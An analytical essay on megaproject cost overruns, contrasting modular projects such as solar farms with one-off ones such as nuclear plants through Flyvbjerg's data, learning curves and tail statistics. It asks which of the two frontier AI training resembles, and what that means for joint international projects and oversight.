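# Modular and one-off megaprojects, and which of them AI training resembles

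## What megaprojects, modules and frontier training runs are

Solar farms and nuclear power plants both generate electricity and can cost more than a billion dollars, but solar farms stay within budget far more often. In *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), which compares the Olympic Games with other large investments, 61 percent of 41 solar projects came in at or below budget, compared with 3 percent of 196 nuclear plants. A leading explanation is that a solar crew installs the same panel thousands of times, while a reactor's builders mostly carry out a special design once, on one site. AI companies now build data centers of similar cost and use them to train models. It is not obvious whether this work is more like building a solar farm or a nuclear plant.

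### How researchers measure large projects

Much of the evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, and his collaborators. *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2017) defines a megaproject as a large, complex venture that typically costs a billion dollars or more, takes many years, involves several public and private parties and affects millions of people. Examples include high-speed railways, dams, airports, wind farms, new aircraft and particle accelerators. Researchers don't always apply the billion-dollar threshold. The database behind *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) covers 23 types of project, whose average sizes start at $35 million, so findings about "big projects" are not always about megaprojects.

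Overrun is usually measured from the final investment decision, the formal commitment to build. Cost overrun is the actual cost divided by the cost planners estimated at that decision, adjusted for inflation. For example, if a plant is approved at $2.0 billion and ends up costing $3.3 billion while prices rise by 10 percent, it cost $3.0 billion in approval-year prices. Its overrun is 3.0 divided by 2.0, or 1.5, which means it cost 50 percent more than estimated. Measured this way, Flyvbjerg and colleagues find an average overrun of 1.01 for solar farms and 2.20 for nuclear plants. Some papers, such as *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), subtract one from the ratio, which would make the overrun in the example 0.5.

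A project's overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. The same plant's overrun would be 2.0 against an early feasibility study that guessed $1.5 billion, but only 1.2 against a revised budget of $2.5 billion drawn up after design changes. The managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, which join Denmark's main islands to each other and Denmark to Sweden, wanted to use the later budget as the baseline. They also wanted to exclude increases from design changes that politicians had approved, for instance to protect the environment. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter refused in *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003) because they thought the measure should show whether the people who decided to build were well informed at the time. That is a good reason, but the resulting ratio does not separate poor forecasts from poor construction or changes of mind.

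Schedule overrun is the same calculation applied to time. Dams take 45 percent longer than planned on average, according to Flyvbjerg. At that rate, a dam planned to take ten years would take fourteen and a half.

A benefit shortfall is the part of a project's promised benefit that it fails to deliver. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, divide actual by estimated benefits, normally for the first year of operation because whole-life figures hardly exist. They find that railways cost on average 1.40 times their estimates and deliver 0.66 times their estimated benefits, so about a third of the expected passengers did not turn up. On those averages, a line that promised $1.50 of benefit for every dollar of cost would return about 70 cents. A project can exceed its budget and still be worthwhile. The Great Belt road bridge cost 45 percent more than estimated, but its benefits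 were 90 percent above forecast and it made a profit. In about 80 percent of the investments that Flyvbjerg and Bester examined, however, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs.

### The iron law and its figures

Flyvbjerg summarizes this record as the "iron law of megaprojects": over budget, over time, under benefits, over and over again. The best-known numbers behind it appear in Flyvbjerg (2014), *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, and again in the 2017 text. About one in ten megaprojects is on budget, one in ten is on schedule, and one in ten delivers its promised benefits. Multiplying these shares implies that roughly one project in a thousand succeeds on all three counts. Even if each share were two in ten, he adds, the result would be eight in a thousand.

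The multiplication is shaky because it treats budget, schedule and benefits as independent. Flyvbjerg writes that delays cause both cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, so a project that finishes on time is more likely to finish on budget too. If the three shares are right, more than one in a thousand projects should succeed on all three.

A later count avoids the problem by measuring the combinations directly. Flyvbjerg and Gardner, summarizing their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, report that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent meet their targets for budget, time and benefits. The share on budget is far higher than one in ten, most likely because the newer figure covers a broader and more ordinary population of projects. The figures by project type in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, weighted by the number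 of projects in each, also average about 48 percent. Nearly half of those projects are IT projects, which often stay within budget, but without them the share is still about 39 percent. "Nine in ten run over" is therefore a fair description of nuclear plants and the Olympics but too gloomy for large projects in general. The later count does support the claim that very few projects deliver everything their promoters promised.

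### Modules, bespoke designs and platforms

Flyvbjerg and colleagues take their definition of a module from *Design Rules* (2000), by the management scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark. A module is a unit whose parts depend strongly on one another and only weakly on the parts of other units. Shared design rules, such as the dimensions of a plug, let the units fit together. As long as designers follow these rules, they can change the inside of one unit without changing the others, and problems inside a unit tend not to spread.

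The opposite of modular is bespoke, which means made for one place and one purpose, and usually the only one of its kind. Handmade shoes are bespoke, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe most nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams the same way. Real projects fall between the extremes. A road, for example, has standard elements but must fit the ground it crosses. The same researchers acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to measure modularity, so much of the work in this field depends on judgment about which projects count as modular.

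Planners can divide a project into modules without repeating any of them, and this difference between decomposition and repetition matters more than any other for what follows. A government that splits a new airport into forty contracts, for a runway, a terminal, a baggage system, fire protection, a railway station and so on, is decomposing the project, because each contractor designs a different thing. This helps because a late car park need not delay the runway. But the airport cannot open until all the parts work together, and nobody on the project builds a second baggage system, so lessons from the first come too late to help. Building a solar farm involves repetition, because the crew installs row after row of identical panels and can correct mistakes made on the first row by the tenth.

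A project can repeat a design without a factory. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a program in Nepal, which Flyvbjerg helped plan, to build 20,000 schools and classrooms from three basic designs. The slope of the mountain determined which design a village used, and local people did the building. The planners could apply what they learned from one school or district to the next. The paper also contrasts "modular and replicable" projects with "bespoke and one-off" ones, which puts decomposition and repetition on a single scale. This shorthand is convenient, but it doesn't fit the forty-contract airport, which was divided into parts that did not repeat.

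A platform strategy is a looser form of repetition, in which the product changes. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, define a platform as a set of parts, interfaces and processes that several applications share. Apple, for example, developed the iPod from a music player into the iPhone in under seven years. The builders of a platform start small, and at each step they can correct a mistake, change direction or stop before they have spent too much money to turn back. Ansar and Flyvbjerg contrast this with the British government's attempt, from 2002, to give the health service in England a suite of new computer systems under one national program. The budget had grown from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion by 2011, when the government decided to dismantle the program.

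### The three layers of a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. It is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer makes the model through a series of training runs in a data center. People who speak of "an AI project" may mean the data center and its power supply, the training runs, or the model itself.

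The data center comes closest to ordinary construction. It contains racks of servers with specialized chips, the network that connects them, cooling equipment, and a power supply from the grid, on-site generators or both. The racks are near-identical, and an owner can often start using one hall while crews build the next. Flyvbjerg lists server farms with wind and solar farms as things that can grow unit by unit. Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and count data centers among the "modular natives", their term for things that are modular from conception, such as solar farms, which consist of solar cells. They also say they still need data to test the theory on data centers. The land, the permits and above all the electricity tie the building to its location, and these are probably where it is least modular.

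A solar panel produces current whether or not its neighbor works, but the chips in a large training run typically depend on one another. Thousands of them share one calculation and exchange results at every step, so a single faulty chip can stop the others until engineers remove it and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The racks that hold the chips are easy to repeat, but during a run they are rather poor modules under Baldwin and Clark's definition, which requires modules to depend only weakly on one another.

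A training run is one continuous use of a computing cluster to set or adjust a model's parameters. Developers usually begin with many short runs on small models to compare data mixtures and settings and to predict how a bigger model will behave. In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the developer's software rewards the model for successful answers or actions, such as a correct proof or a working program.

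Small experiments are a fairly pure case of repetition, because they are cheap and numerous and produce results quickly. A pretraining run at an untried size is closer to a one-off, although the team will reuse much of its software and method from the previous run. It differs from a reactor, though, in that it can be useful before it is finished. Flyvbjerg points out that a reactor that is 95 percent complete is of no use. If a developer halts a pretraining run at 95 percent, the last checkpoint is normally a working model, though somewhat weaker than planned, and the developer can start several different reinforcement learning runs from it.

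A finished model can be copied exactly, and for almost nothing compared with the cost of training it, which no solar panel manufacturer can match. But the model itself is not assembled from separate parts, because training adjusts its parameters in relation to one another. Developers can attach small add-ons afterwards, but they cannot at present have one contractor develop the model's chemistry and another its grammar, then combine the two. They can use a platform strategy across successive models, with shared data, code and tests.

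Whether AI training is modular can therefore depend on the layer. Someone thinking of the racks may well say yes, and someone thinking of the inside of a model will say no. For someone thinking of the runs, the answer depends on which runs. A fair amount of the disagreement may come from people looking at different layers.

Whether AI training resembles modular or one-off projects matters for governance. Proposals for a joint international AI project assume that states could build data centers and train models fast enough to make the effort worthwhile. That is easier to believe if the work mostly repeats units that somebody has already mastered, since the partners could divide up the sites and copy what worked at the first one. If each step is a special design, several governments would be jointly managing the kind of project that most often runs late. Oversight is also easier when units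 repeat, because inspectors can develop a routine for halls full of similar chips and check the hundredth hall much as they checked the tenth. With a single run of unprecedented size, they have no close earlier case to compare it with, and perhaps only one chance to intervene before the model exists and someone can copy it.

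## Why repeating a standard unit should lower cost and risk, and when it should not

Repeating a unit could help a large project in five ways. Builders get better with practice, a fault in one unit does not spread to the rest, estimation errors partly cancel out across units, finished units can start working before the others are built, and a short schedule leaves less time for surprises. Each of these benefits depends on conditions that a project can fail to meet even when it looks modular. There are also long-standing, reasonable arguments for building one large unit instead.

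### Learning from one unit to the next

Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported in 1936 that the labor time for an additional aircraft fell by 20 percent every time production doubled, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount. The general pattern now bears his name. Wright's law is

c(z) = c₁ × z^(−α)

where z is the number of units produced so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, c(z) is the cost of unit number z, and α determines how fast cost falls. Each doubling of z multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). The learning rate, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines it, is therefore 1 − 2^(−α), and a rate of 20 percent corresponds to an α of about 0.32. After ten doublings, at the 1,024th unit, the cost is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent of the first unit's cost. Small differences in the rate matter a lot over that distance. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give 5 to 30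 percent as the usual range, and ten doublings at those rates leave 60 percent and 3 percent of the original cost.

If unit cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of the number built, the eighth unit should cost about half as much as the first. Even a short series should therefore save money if the builders learn at all. Later savings come more slowly because each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before, and the tenth takes 512. Sometimes builders mostly discover that the job is harder than they thought, and costs rise with experience, as they have for nuclear plants in several countries. Flyvbjerg calls this negative learning.

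It is also uncertain how much of a falling cost curve comes from experience. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets out the usual reasoning, that production gives a firm or industry experience, which leads to improvements that cut costs. But if cumulative production z grows as e^(gt), where t is time, and cost falls as e^(−mt) for unrelated reasons, such as research in another industry, then cost is proportional to z^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with α = m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits this observation to Sahal (1979) and adds that cumulative production has in practice grown so smoothly that the two explanations lead to similar forecasts. The difference still matters to a buyer, who should build more now if experience lowers costs but wait if time does.

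For solar panels, the standard success story, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report a learning rate of 20 percent, production that doubles about every three years, and a 90 percent cost reduction in a decade. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, the decade's 3.3 doublings would cut them by only about half. A 90 percent reduction would take about ten doublings. Either the figures don't all measure the same thing, or something other than accumulated production caused much of the reduction.

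In theory, modularity helps explain why some designs improve faster than others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology with n components, where changing any one of them alters the costs of d components, including itself. Each step of the model picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and the components it affects, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows a power law with exponent α = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component.

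When γ = 1 and no component affects any other, so that d = 1, cost halves with every doubling of attempts. If each change touches three components, cost falls by about 20 percent per doubling, close to Wright's figure for aircraft, and if it touches six, by about 11 percent. The number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a machine with ten thousand parts can improve as fast as one with ten, provided that each part affects equally few others. When a few parts have many more connections than the rest, they become bottlenecks, and the technology improves in jumps separated by long pauses.

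This is a model, not a measurement, and it counts attempts at improvement rather than units built. It yields Wright's law only if builders try something new at a steady rate as they build. Under this model, a crew that installed the same panel in the same way a thousand times would learn nothing, because repetition only gives people the chance to experiment cheaply.

Learning also explains low costs better than it explains small overruns. A single solar farm adds almost nothing to the panel industry's experience, so most of the learning took place before the farm's planners set a budget. They benefit by buying a product whose price they already know. The crew also improves from row to row, but that is probably the smaller benefit.

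### Keeping a fault in one place

The classic argument for building in parts comes from an essay on complex systems by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. He describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts and have to stop work whenever a customer telephones. Tempus puts each watch together in one go, and if he stops before finishing, it falls apart. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins these in groups of ten, and then joins the groups, which means 111 small assemblies per watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current assembly.

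*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) compares two watchmakers who lose whatever assembly they are working on when a call interrupts them. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, while Hora builds his from small ones. If there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus finishes a watch on about 44 attempts in a million, and Hora completes nine in ten of his small assemblies. Simon roughly calculated Hora's advantage at 4,000 to one. The ratio is nearer 2,000 to one, because the expected number of parts handled per finished watch is about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora, but working in small assemblies still prevents most of the lost work. Checkpoints protect a training run in much the same way, by limiting how much work an interruption can destroy.

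Hora's method works because his subassemblies hold together on their own and a problem in one does not disturb the others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the second condition in statistical terms, saying that variance in a modular design appears mainly within modules and less between them. But Simon thought that real systems are at best nearly decomposable, with weak links between their parts, and even a weak link can spread a failure. For example, a hundred identical generators that share one fuel line all stop when the line breaks.

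Hora's subassemblies don't have to be alike for this to work. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) says that dividing a system into modules serves to manage complexity, let people work in parallel and leave room for an uncertain future. The forty-contract airport can achieve all three and still gain almost nothing from learning.

### When errors cancel out

Suppose a project consists of n units with the same expected cost, and each unit's actual cost varies around that figure by the same typical amount. If the errors are independent, some units will cost more than expected and others less, so the errors partly cancel. The relative spread of the total cost is then 1/√n times that of a single unit. With a hundred units, the factor is 0.10, so if a single unit typically misses its estimate by 30 percent, the project typically misses by 3 percent.

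Real errors are seldom independent, because the same steel price, contractor or design can affect every unit. Let r be the correlation between the costs of any two units, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The factor becomes

√(r + (1 − r)/n)

For a hundred units and a modest correlation of 0.2, the factor is 0.46, and the project typically misses by 14 percent, compared with 3 percent if the units were uncorrelated. Adding more units hardly helps, because the factor cannot fall below √r, which is 0.45 here. A shared design fault can therefore undo most of the gain from having many units.

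Learning and pooling are somewhat at odds, because builders learn fastest when every unit is the same, but identical units share every flaw in the design. A worker who drops a panel breaks only that panel, while a faulty seal in the standard design may ruin them all. It is sensible to build a few units, find out what is wrong with them and only then build the rest. Flyvbjerg similarly recommends experimenting with a few modules until delivery goes smoothly, then going to full scale. A developer who orders all thousand units on the first day to save time risks repeating the same flaw in every unit before learning from any of them.

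Pooling has other limits. It narrows the spread of errors without changing their average, so if units cost on average 20 percent more than estimated, a project of a thousand units will probably run about 20 percent over too. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also note that when a distribution has infinite variance, averages converge too slowly to be of practical use. For example, if the chance of exceeding a large value x falls as x^(−1.5), the typical error of an average shrinks with the cube root of the number of units instead of the square root. Averaging over a hundred units would then reduce the error to about 22 percent of its size for one unit, instead of 10 percent.

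Finally, a project's total cost is the sum of the costs of its parts, but its opening date usually depends on the last part to be finished. If the airport's forty contractors each have a 95 percent chance of finishing on time, independently of one another, the chance that all forty do is 13 percent. Dividing a project into many parts therefore makes its total cost more predictable but can make its opening date less predictable, unless the parts are useful before the last one is finished.

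### Early use and short schedules

A half-built solar farm can produce half its planned power, while a reactor must be finished before it produces any. The financial effect can be large. If builders finish one block of a ten-block plant every quarter, and each block starts work as soon as it is ready, the first will have run for nine quarters by the time the tenth is complete, the second for eight, and so on. Together the blocks will have delivered 45 block-quarters of output, more than the full plant produces in a year, before an all-or-nothing plant on the same schedule delivers anything.

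Tesla built its battery factory in Nevada on this principle. Construction began in late 2014, and according to Flyvbjerg the company was assembling home batteries in the first finished portion by the third quarter of 2015. When the factory formally opened in July 2016, only three of the 21 planned blocks were complete. In January 2021 Flyvbjerg still described the factory as under construction, but by then Tesla had been using parts of it for more than five years.

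A project can be used before it is finished only if the shared parts are built first. A solar farm can't sell power from its first row of panels until it has a grid connection, and that connection is as all-or-nothing as a reactor. Customers must also want what the unfinished project provides, which rules out a bridge that reaches only halfway across a river.

Short schedules reduce risk more directly. Flyvbjerg proposes a "First Law of Forecasting", under which forecasts are fairly reliable for the first year and worth little beyond three to five. He bases it on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades comparing expert predictions of elections, economic growth, wars and similar events with what happened. The experts did best when predicting one year ahead, and at three to five years they were about as accurate as chance. If Flyvbjerg is right, sponsors approving a ten-year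 project cannot reliably predict the prices, regulations and demand it will depend on.

Flyvbjerg calls his law an overgeneralization, since weather forecasts lose their value after about ten days while forecasts of life expectancy hold up for decades. He also thinks Tetlock's results may be too optimistic, because many of the questions had yes-or-no answers and a construction budget does not. He doesn't mention that elections and wars are a poor guide to how much concrete a dam will need, which engineers can work out well in advance. And if the errors in long-range cost forecasts were random, projects would come in below budget about as often as above it. They usually come in above it, which suggests that optimism or salesmanship contributes to the errors as well as distance in time.

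Long projects overrun more often, as Flyvbjerg says, but part of the cause may be their difficulty rather than their length. Difficult projects take longer and also produce more surprises, and a shorter deadline would not make a reactor simpler.

A project that advances in short steps can also be stopped early. Suppose a $1 billion program has a 30 percent chance of proving worthless. If the sponsors would find out only at the end, their expected loss from that possibility is $300 million. If the first $100 million stage would reveal the problem, the expected loss is $30 million. Google did something like this with its camera-equipped glasses, which it withdrew after eight months when the prototype met criticism and legal action over privacy and safety. The Channel Tunnel's owners could not do the same when the passengers they expected did not appear, because the tunnel was already built.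 The calculation assumes that the early stage reveals the fatal problem and that the people in charge will then stop. Some problems appear only at full size, and in that case a series of small successes may encourage the sponsors to go ahead with an expensive project that fails.

### Modularity and speed together

Flyvbjerg combines modularity and speed in a two-by-two scheme of ways to make something big. His names for the four types are blunt.

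| | Bespoke, one-off | Modular, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Forced scale-up: low quality, as with many Olympic venues | Smart scale-up: Tesla's battery factory, the schools in Nepal |
| **Slow** | Dumb scale-up: Japan's Monju reactor | Fumbled scale-up: Netto's discount stores in Britain |

Netto, a Danish retailer, and its British partner Sainsbury's had a store format they could copy easily, but they opened only 16 stores in three years before giving up, while their German competitors had hundreds. Flyvbjerg considers this the mildest of the three failures. He ranks forced scale-up, which means rushing a one-off, as worse than a slow one-off because it wastes resources faster and on a larger scale. The rush typically comes from outside the project, from a fixed opening date or pressure from politicians or senior managers. If frontier training runs are mostly one-offs, competition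 between developers would make them cases of forced scale-up.

He also distinguishes speed from fast-tracking, which means starting construction before the designs are complete. The Nepal program finished its designs first and then built quickly. On his account, a project can safely go fast by repeating something that already works, but not by skipping design work.

The scheme is useful for describing projects, but it predicts less than it seems to. Planners can see at the outset whether a design repeats, but not whether the project will be fast, which is partly what they want to know. Netto's venture counts as fumbled only because it turned out slow. Flyvbjerg also chose the examples to illustrate the four types, so they don't test the scheme.

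### The case for large or integrated units

Engineers have a geometric reason to build big. A tank that is twice as long, wide and deep holds eight times as much but needs only four times as much wall. If cost follows the area of the wall, a tank with ten times the capacity costs about 4.6 times as much. Ten small tanks would then cost about 2.15 times as much as one large tank that holds the same amount.

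Learning makes up only some of this difference. If the ten small tanks are the first of their kind and the learning rate is 20 percent, they still cost about 36 percent more than the large one. With a hundred even smaller tanks, the penalty grows to about 50 percent, because the extra learning does not quite offset the cost of the extra wall. But if the factory has already made a thousand small tanks for other customers, the next ten would cost less than a quarter as much as the large tank. On these assumptions, small units are cheaper mainly when a project can draw on experience gained on other customers' orders, so a project that has to invent its own standard unit starts at a disadvantage.

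Ansar and Flyvbjerg favor repetition, but they also summarize the economic literature in favor of scale. Average costs can keep falling as output grows, and a company that builds enough capacity early may leave its competitors too little demand to operate efficiently. Flyvbjerg also reports that the average offshore wind turbine grew three to four times larger after 2011, and that this growth, together with faster installation of each turbine, greatly reduced the days of work per megawatt. Because the industry enlarged its standard unit while repeating it, some of the credit usually given to modularity belongs to scale.

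Standard interfaces also carry a risk, because designers have to write the rules for them early, when they know least about the system. If the rules turn out to be wrong, changing them means changing everything on both sides of the interface. In Ansar and Flyvbjerg's account, successful platforms first incubate in a small niche until their builders have found something worth repeating. Standardization would then be the second step, and a project in a new field may not have reached it.

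Intel's development of its Itanium processor shows how changes to one module can disrupt others. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes a journalist's account of the effort, which involved as many as 500 people. The architects had divided the chip into modules and given each to a separate group. When the team first put the modules together on a plan in mid-1996, the modules were far too big for a chip that Intel could make economically, and they kept growing as the groups refined them. A new manufacturing process solved most of that problem but set the project back a few months. Engineers then began to speed up slow signals in individual modules, but many of the changes disrupted the timing elsewhere, so one group's improvement could create new work for several hundred other people.

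Ethiraj and Levinthal used a computer simulation to study this kind of mistake. They represented a system as a set of yes-or-no choices whose effects on performance depend on one another. Simulated designers divided the choices into modules, which did not necessarily match the system's true structure, and tried to improve each module by making small changes and by mixing and matching. With too few modules, progress was slow and the designers could settle on an inferior design. Too many modules did more damage, because improving one kept disrupting the others, and the system could keep changing without getting any better. Moderate disruption helped, however, by pushing the designers away from mediocre solutions.

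Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson found in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001) that patented inventions combining moderately interdependent components drew the most citations from later patents, while those combining highly interdependent components drew fewer. So strong interdependence makes a design hard to improve, but removing all interdependence is not ideal either.

How much this counts against repetition depends on what a project has to invent. A solar developer buys panels from a manufacturer that has already worked out how their parts interact, so the developer has little need to discover how best to divide the system into modules. The warning applies fully to anyone who divides a new and poorly understood system among separate teams. Ten partners who each took on one part of a new AI model would be in the same position as Intel's groups in 1996, probably with less contact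 between them.

Even when work is divided well, firms cannot each attend only to their own part. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing knowledge in loosely coupled networks*, argue that companies need to know more about technology than they use in their own production. In their account, how much more depends on how interdependent the components are and how unevenly the knowledge behind them advances. Another paper by Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) develops the idea using aircraft engine control systems. A company that buys components from specialists still has to notice when one technology has advanced faster than the others, and to deal with interactions that nobody predicted. In a project with many partners, this means that at least one of them must understand the whole system, including the parts it has handed to others. Planners who rely on modular work to keep each partner's knowledge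 separate tend to overlook this.

### Six tests for a project

Six questions follow from these mechanisms and limits. They can be asked about a whole project or one layer of it, since the racks in a data center may pass a question that the training run on them fails. Answering them takes judgment. A solar farm passes all six fairly easily, apart from its grid connection. The forty-contract airport does well on containing faults and, if its planners are competent, on interfaces, but poorly on most of the others. None of the questions covers economies of size, so a project can pass all six and still cost more than one large unit would have.

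1. Same unit repeated: do the builders make the same thing many times, or have they only divided the work into different parts? Units that others have already built count, if they really are the same.
2. Standard interfaces: do the units connect through rules that designers can leave alone for the length of the project?
3. Useful when partly complete: if work stopped halfway, would the sponsors have roughly half of what they wanted, or nothing?
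4. Short cycle: how long does it take to build a unit and find out whether it works? A year or less is good. Beyond three to five years, planners are relying heavily on luck.
5. Lessons carried over: do the people or records from one unit reach the next in time to change it, and is anyone free to make the change?
6. Faults contained: if one unit fails, do the others keep working, and would a flaw in the common design come to light before the builders had copied it everywhere?

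## What databases of completed projects show

If repetition lowers cost and risk, projects built from standard units should overrun less than special designs. Flyvbjerg and his collaborators have compared more than 11,000 completed projects, and the modular ones overran much less. But they decided which types of project to call modular after ranking all the types by overrun, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears from the statistics.

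### Overruns in 23 types of project

Flyvbjerg and colleagues have records on more than 16,000 projects, with comparable cost data for 11,011 of them. These projects are in 126 countries and cost $4.97 trillion in total, in 2025 prices. The records come from the owners' accounts and from public sources such as auditors' reports and academic research. The researchers left out figures from interviews, questionnaires and newspapers. They measured every overrun from the final investment decision, after removing inflation. Eight of the 23 project types give an idea of the range of overruns.

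| Project type | Number of projects | Mean cost overrun (1.0 = on budget) | Share costing more than 1.5 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2.4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7.1% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 1.14 | 9.6% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10.0% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18.3% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 54.6% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76.2% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52.0% |

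The researchers classify four project types as modular natives: solar power, built from solar cells; electricity transmission, built from lines, transformers and substations; wind power, built from turbines; and pipelines, built from pipes, valves and pumps. The 612 projects of these types cost on average 1.12 times their estimates, compared with 1.54 times for the 10,399 projects of the other 19 types. Costs exceeded the estimate by more than half in 8.3 percent of the modular native projects and 18.7 percent of the others.

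### What the tail parameter means

Flyvbjerg and colleagues care more about the extreme cases than about the averages. A company can usually absorb a cost 10 percent above its estimate, but a cost ten times the estimate may bankrupt it. To describe these cases, they took the projects that ran over budget and fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects with an overrun above x is

P(overrun > x) = (x₀ / x)^α

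where x₀ is the point at which the tail begins and α, the tail parameter, determines how quickly large overruns become rare. Each doubling of x leaves a fraction 2^(−α) of the projects. The estimates are 2.63 for modular natives and 0.97 for the rest, so each doubling leaves about 16 percent of the projects in the native group and 51 percent in the other.

The relative difference between the groups grows with the size of the overrun. Suppose 1,000 projects in each group cost at least 1.5 times their estimates. If the fitted curves hold from there, about 160 of the native projects would cost at least 3 times their estimates, 26 at least 6 times and 4 at least 12 times. In the other group, about 510, 260 and 130 projects would reach those same levels.

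The average overrun is finite only if α is above 1. When α is exactly 1, each doubling in the size of the overrun halves the number of projects, so the rare, enormous overruns add as much to the average as the common, small ones. Because the curve has no upper limit, the average is infinite. The variance depends on the square of the overrun, which quadruples with each doubling, so it is finite only if α is above 2. On this basis, Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that modular natives carry finite and predictable risk, while other projects carry infinite and unpredictable risk.

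"Infinite" describes the fitted curve. In practice, it means a single new case can move the average of past overruns a long way. Every real overrun is finite, because sponsors run out of money or patience.

The claim is also too broad. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research program that also compares 23 project types, reports that only IT has an α of 1 or less. If so, dams, railways and nuclear plants each have a finite average overrun when analyzed separately. IT makes up just over half of the comparison group and is probably the main reason the group's α is 0.97. The difference between the two kinds of risk would then be mostly a difference between IT and the other project types.

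### How much the comparison proves

The main weakness is how the researchers formed the groups. They ranked the 23 types by mean overrun, saw that the top ones looked modular and the bottom ones bespoke, and classified the top four as modular natives. The top four types in such a ranking will have lower overruns than the rest, whatever they have in common. There are 8,855 ways to choose four types out of 23, so naming these four before seeing the results would have been an impressive prediction. Flyvbjerg had described solar and wind farms as modular some years earlier, which is some support for the grouping, but he had also been collecting cost data for decades and may already have known that their overruns were low.

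The findings depend heavily on how the paper classifies projects. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 native projects, and their results are almost identical to those of roads, which the paper puts in the other group. Both cross miles of varied ground and consist of similar sections laid end to end, so it is hard to see why pipelines should count as perfectly modular and roads should not. The paper says only that roads also contain significant bespoke elements.

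Moving pipelines out of the native group would widen the gap, because the remaining 175 native projects average 1.08. Taking IT out of the comparison group has a larger effect, in the opposite direction. It lowers that group's mean from 1.54 to about 1.33, which reduces the native group's advantage from 42 percentage points of overrun to about 21. The share of comparison projects with overruns above 50 percent stays at about 19 percent.

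The data on solar power, the leading example, cover 41 projects, and only one of them falls in the 2.4 percent tail. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be from nearly zero to about 13 percent, which is higher than the figure for roads.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also report an inconsistent result from a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether one group tends to rank higher than another. They use it to compare the tails of the two groups and report a statistic of 4.55 with a p-value below 0.001. For two groups, 4.55 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, and a p-value below 0.001 would require a statistic of at least 10.8. They also use Mood's median test to show that the two values of α differ, although that test ordinarily compares medians. These errors, if they are errors, probably don't matter much, because a simple comparison of 8.3 and 18.7 percent puts the difference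 at more than six standard errors. Choosing the groups after seeing the outcomes is a more serious problem, and no significance test corrects for it.

Factors other than modularity could also explain the differences between project types. Average duration ranges from one to 14 years across the types, and the paper does not adjust its two-group comparison for duration or size. The researchers did check that the tails were not an artifact of size, duration, period or data source, but mainly at the level of the 23 types. Some project types also fit the theory poorly. Mining projects average 1.27, well below buildings at 1.58, even though a mine has to fit its ore body and many buildings repeat the same floor. Fossil-fuel power plants average 1.18, close to pipelines. Long experience with a technology might explain these results better than modularity does.

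Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They describe their two categories as a workaround, because there is no accepted measure of modularity. They think the projects in their sample probably performed better than projects in general, because organizations that keep and share good records tend to be better managed. They also note the small samples for solar, wind and transmission, and say that nobody should fully accept a theory based on one dataset and one study. Above all, they want other researchers to replicate the test with more and better data. Only 141 of the projects are Chinese, so the paper's larger argument, that modularity explains China's industrial success, goes well beyond what the database can test.

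In a better test, people who had not seen the overruns would score each project on the six questions at the end of the previous section, and researchers would compare the scores with the outcomes, ideally within each type of project as well as between types. Until somebody does this, the ranking shows only that a few highly repetitive kinds of energy project have good cost records and that several kinds of large special project have terrible ones.

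### Other data on energy projects

*An International Comparative Assessment of Construction Cost Overruns for Electricity Infrastructure* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers a separate set of 401 power plants and transmission projects in 57 countries. Nuclear plants went over budget by an average of 117 percent and hydroelectric dams by 71 percent, compared with 8 percent for wind farms and transmission lines and about 1 percent for solar farms.

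These figures match Flyvbjerg's, perhaps too closely to count as independent confirmation. Both datasets contain exactly 50 transmission projects with an average overrun of 8 percent, and roughly 40 solar projects with an average of about 1 percent. Flyvbjerg's database draws partly on academic research, so it most likely includes many of the same cases. If so, the agreement shows that two teams read the same records in the same way, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a replication.

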